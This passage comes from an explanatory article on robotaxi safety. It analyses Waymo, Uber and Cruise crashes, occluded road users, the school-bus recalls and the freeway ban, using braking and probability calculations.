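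The differences are so large that errors in the human rates are unlikely to explain all of them. This is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on these streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths or about freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

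In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue that having fewer crashes overall is not enough, because a car could still drive negligently in some situations or shift risk onto vulnerable people. The school-bus fault, for example, led to 12 citations but no collisions, so it would not have affected Waymo's crash figures.

### Road users the cars could not see

The crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 almost exactly matched the case of the child behind the van. Camera footage described by the NTSB shows five vehicles queued at a stop sign near the school, rather than the double-parked SUV in NHTSA's first account. The girl got out of the last vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She walked to the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was empty, having just dropped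 off a passenger at the school.

The difference affects what the car could have predicted. One double-parked SUV is an ordinary obstruction, but a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. is likely to contain children about to get out.

Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. Citing its own peer-reviewed model, it also says a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, while its car hit her at under 6 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes both claims. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no speed at impact.

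If the human and the car both brake at 8 m/s², the gap between 14 mph and 6 mph means that the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later, which is plausible. But in the model, the human is "in this same situation", already driving at 17 mph when the girl appears, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have passed that queue more slowly.

A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. Over a given braking distance, constant braking takes the same amount off $v^2$ whatever the initial speed. The car slowed from 7.6 to 2.7 m/s, so over the same distance it could have stopped completely from

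$$\sqrt{7.6^2-2.7^2}\approx 7.1\text{ m/s},$$

which is about 16 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Had the car kept to 15 mph for those 40 feet, it would probably have stopped just short of her. This assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance, and it relies on Waymo's rounded figures.

A strict guarantee would have required a much lower speed. By the earlier calculation, a car that allows for a phantom child running at 4 m/s, with a sideways gap of 3 metres, may pass at only 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph). The Waymo car was driving three times as fast, so it was evidently not allowing for the worst case. However, a robotaxi that passed every queue at 2.5 m/s would frustrate the drivers behind it. NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution" concerns the speeds between 2.5 m/s and the car's actual speed, and neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has yet published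 a final answer.

Nyberg and colleagues describe three earlier collisions between Waymo cars and road users hidden behind large vehicles:

- In San Francisco in October 2023, a city bus hid a passenger car at an intersection.
- In San Francisco in February 2024, a delivery truck hid a cyclist at an intersection.
- In Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV that had stopped in the next lane hid a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path.

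Waymo reported only minor injuries, and the reports do not assign blame. Nyberg and colleagues point out that the human drivers also failed to avoid these collisions. Phantom vehicles like those Orzechowski and colleagues place on lanes should cover at least the first and third cases, provided the hidden driver keeps to the assumed speed and direction. The four collisions don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars avoided a crash by slowing down for a hidden road user.

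In May 2026, a Waymo car apparently stopped acting on a police officer's signal after losing sight of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the car stopped when one officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car drove forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. An NHTSA crash report (2026) that may describe the same collision places it in Austin, at 8 mph, with no reported injuries.

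The officer's instruction still applied after the car lost sight of him. A car that tracks its belief support retains the possibility that the officer still wants it to stop until an observation rules that out, which a passing truck does not do. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later.

### When a car acts on wrong information

In the next three cases, the main problem was what the car, or a person helping it, wrongly concluded.

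On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found in its 2019 final report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres from her. With the brakes assumed in these examples, it could have stopped in 49 metres.

The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also, in effect, assigned zero probability to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, it waited one second before braking, a delay that Uber had added to reduce false alarms. The safety driver, who was there to catch such mistakes, had been looking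 at her phone.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side-on collision, so it pulled over to the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, but this car should have stayed where it had stopped. Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

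On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was loading students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

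The car was doing what the theory of asking for help recommends, but the mentor was wrong. How much weight should it have given the answer? Suppose, with invented figures, that its own sensors had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 50. After a "No", the probability is still

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1}\approx 0.16.$$

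A one in six chance that children are boarding is a good reason to keep waiting, since waiting delays the car by only a few seconds. The car could also have asked a second worker. The error rate used here is invented, and outsiders can't work out the real one because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say how often remote workers step in.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

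The January incident happened two months after Waymo finished fixing its cars' behaviour around school buses. It shows how hard it can be to verify a fix, even when the rule is as simple as "stay stopped".

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stopping beside a school bus and then driving around it while students were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said at the time that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the angle at which the car approached.

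In December, Waymo gave a different explanation for the wider pattern, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was harmless until the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. After that, the software would sometimes classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would illegally drive on to get out of the way.

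Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company sent the fix to its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when all of them already had the new software.

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations when it wrote to the company on 20 November, and on 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had put a suitable fix in place (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A week later, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, which had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The district's police chief said Waymo's changes had not resolved the problem (Fox Business, 2025, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). Waymo said the changes had made its cars better than human drivers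 around school buses. By late January the district's count was 23, and the NTSB later began investigating another event on 25 March, reported by Talk1370.

The fix may have corrected the fault that Waymo described but left others in place. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, fewer than the 19 incidents in Austin alone. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused any that came before it. A wrong answer from a remote worker is another cause, and no change to the feature for priority vehicles would remove it.

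In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The incident rate may still have fallen, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix, and almost a year passed afterwards. If there were 25 incidents before the fix and 30 after, for example, the rate would have fallen from 2.8 a week to 0.6. NHTSA has not published its total, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

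Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026, a period of about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. If citations occur at random, 20 weeks without one shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/20=0.15$ a week, or about one every seven weeks. That would be a real improvement on autumn 2025, when the rate was about 1.7 a week. But a citation requires a camera, a complaint and a police officer willing to write it, so some violations may have gone uncited. The software has also presumably changed since March, so the 20 weeks may cover more than one version.

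In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged early on that the recall had not fully solved the problem, and expected the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to finish its final report. The NTSB's preliminary accounts from March 2026 don't yet give a probable cause.

### Taking away the dangerous situation

Waymo had a similar experience with freeway construction zones. It recalled its cars in 2026 after some drove into these zones, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury. One car tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

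California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for officers' hand signals (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which is all of Waymo's driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

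Waymo had no software remedy for the closed lanes when it filed the recall, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. This restriction is much easier to verify than the school-bus fix, because engineers only need a map and a check on the car's route to show that it never enters a freeway. They would need to know every way road crews and police can close a lane to show that the car handles all closed lanes correctly.

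The school districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked for a similar restriction. They wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road, or at least stop offering rides, at the times when children get on and off their buses. That would have prevented nearly all the violations whatever their cause, including the wrong answer from Michigan. Waymo would also have lost some business every school day, and the Austin district says the company refused.
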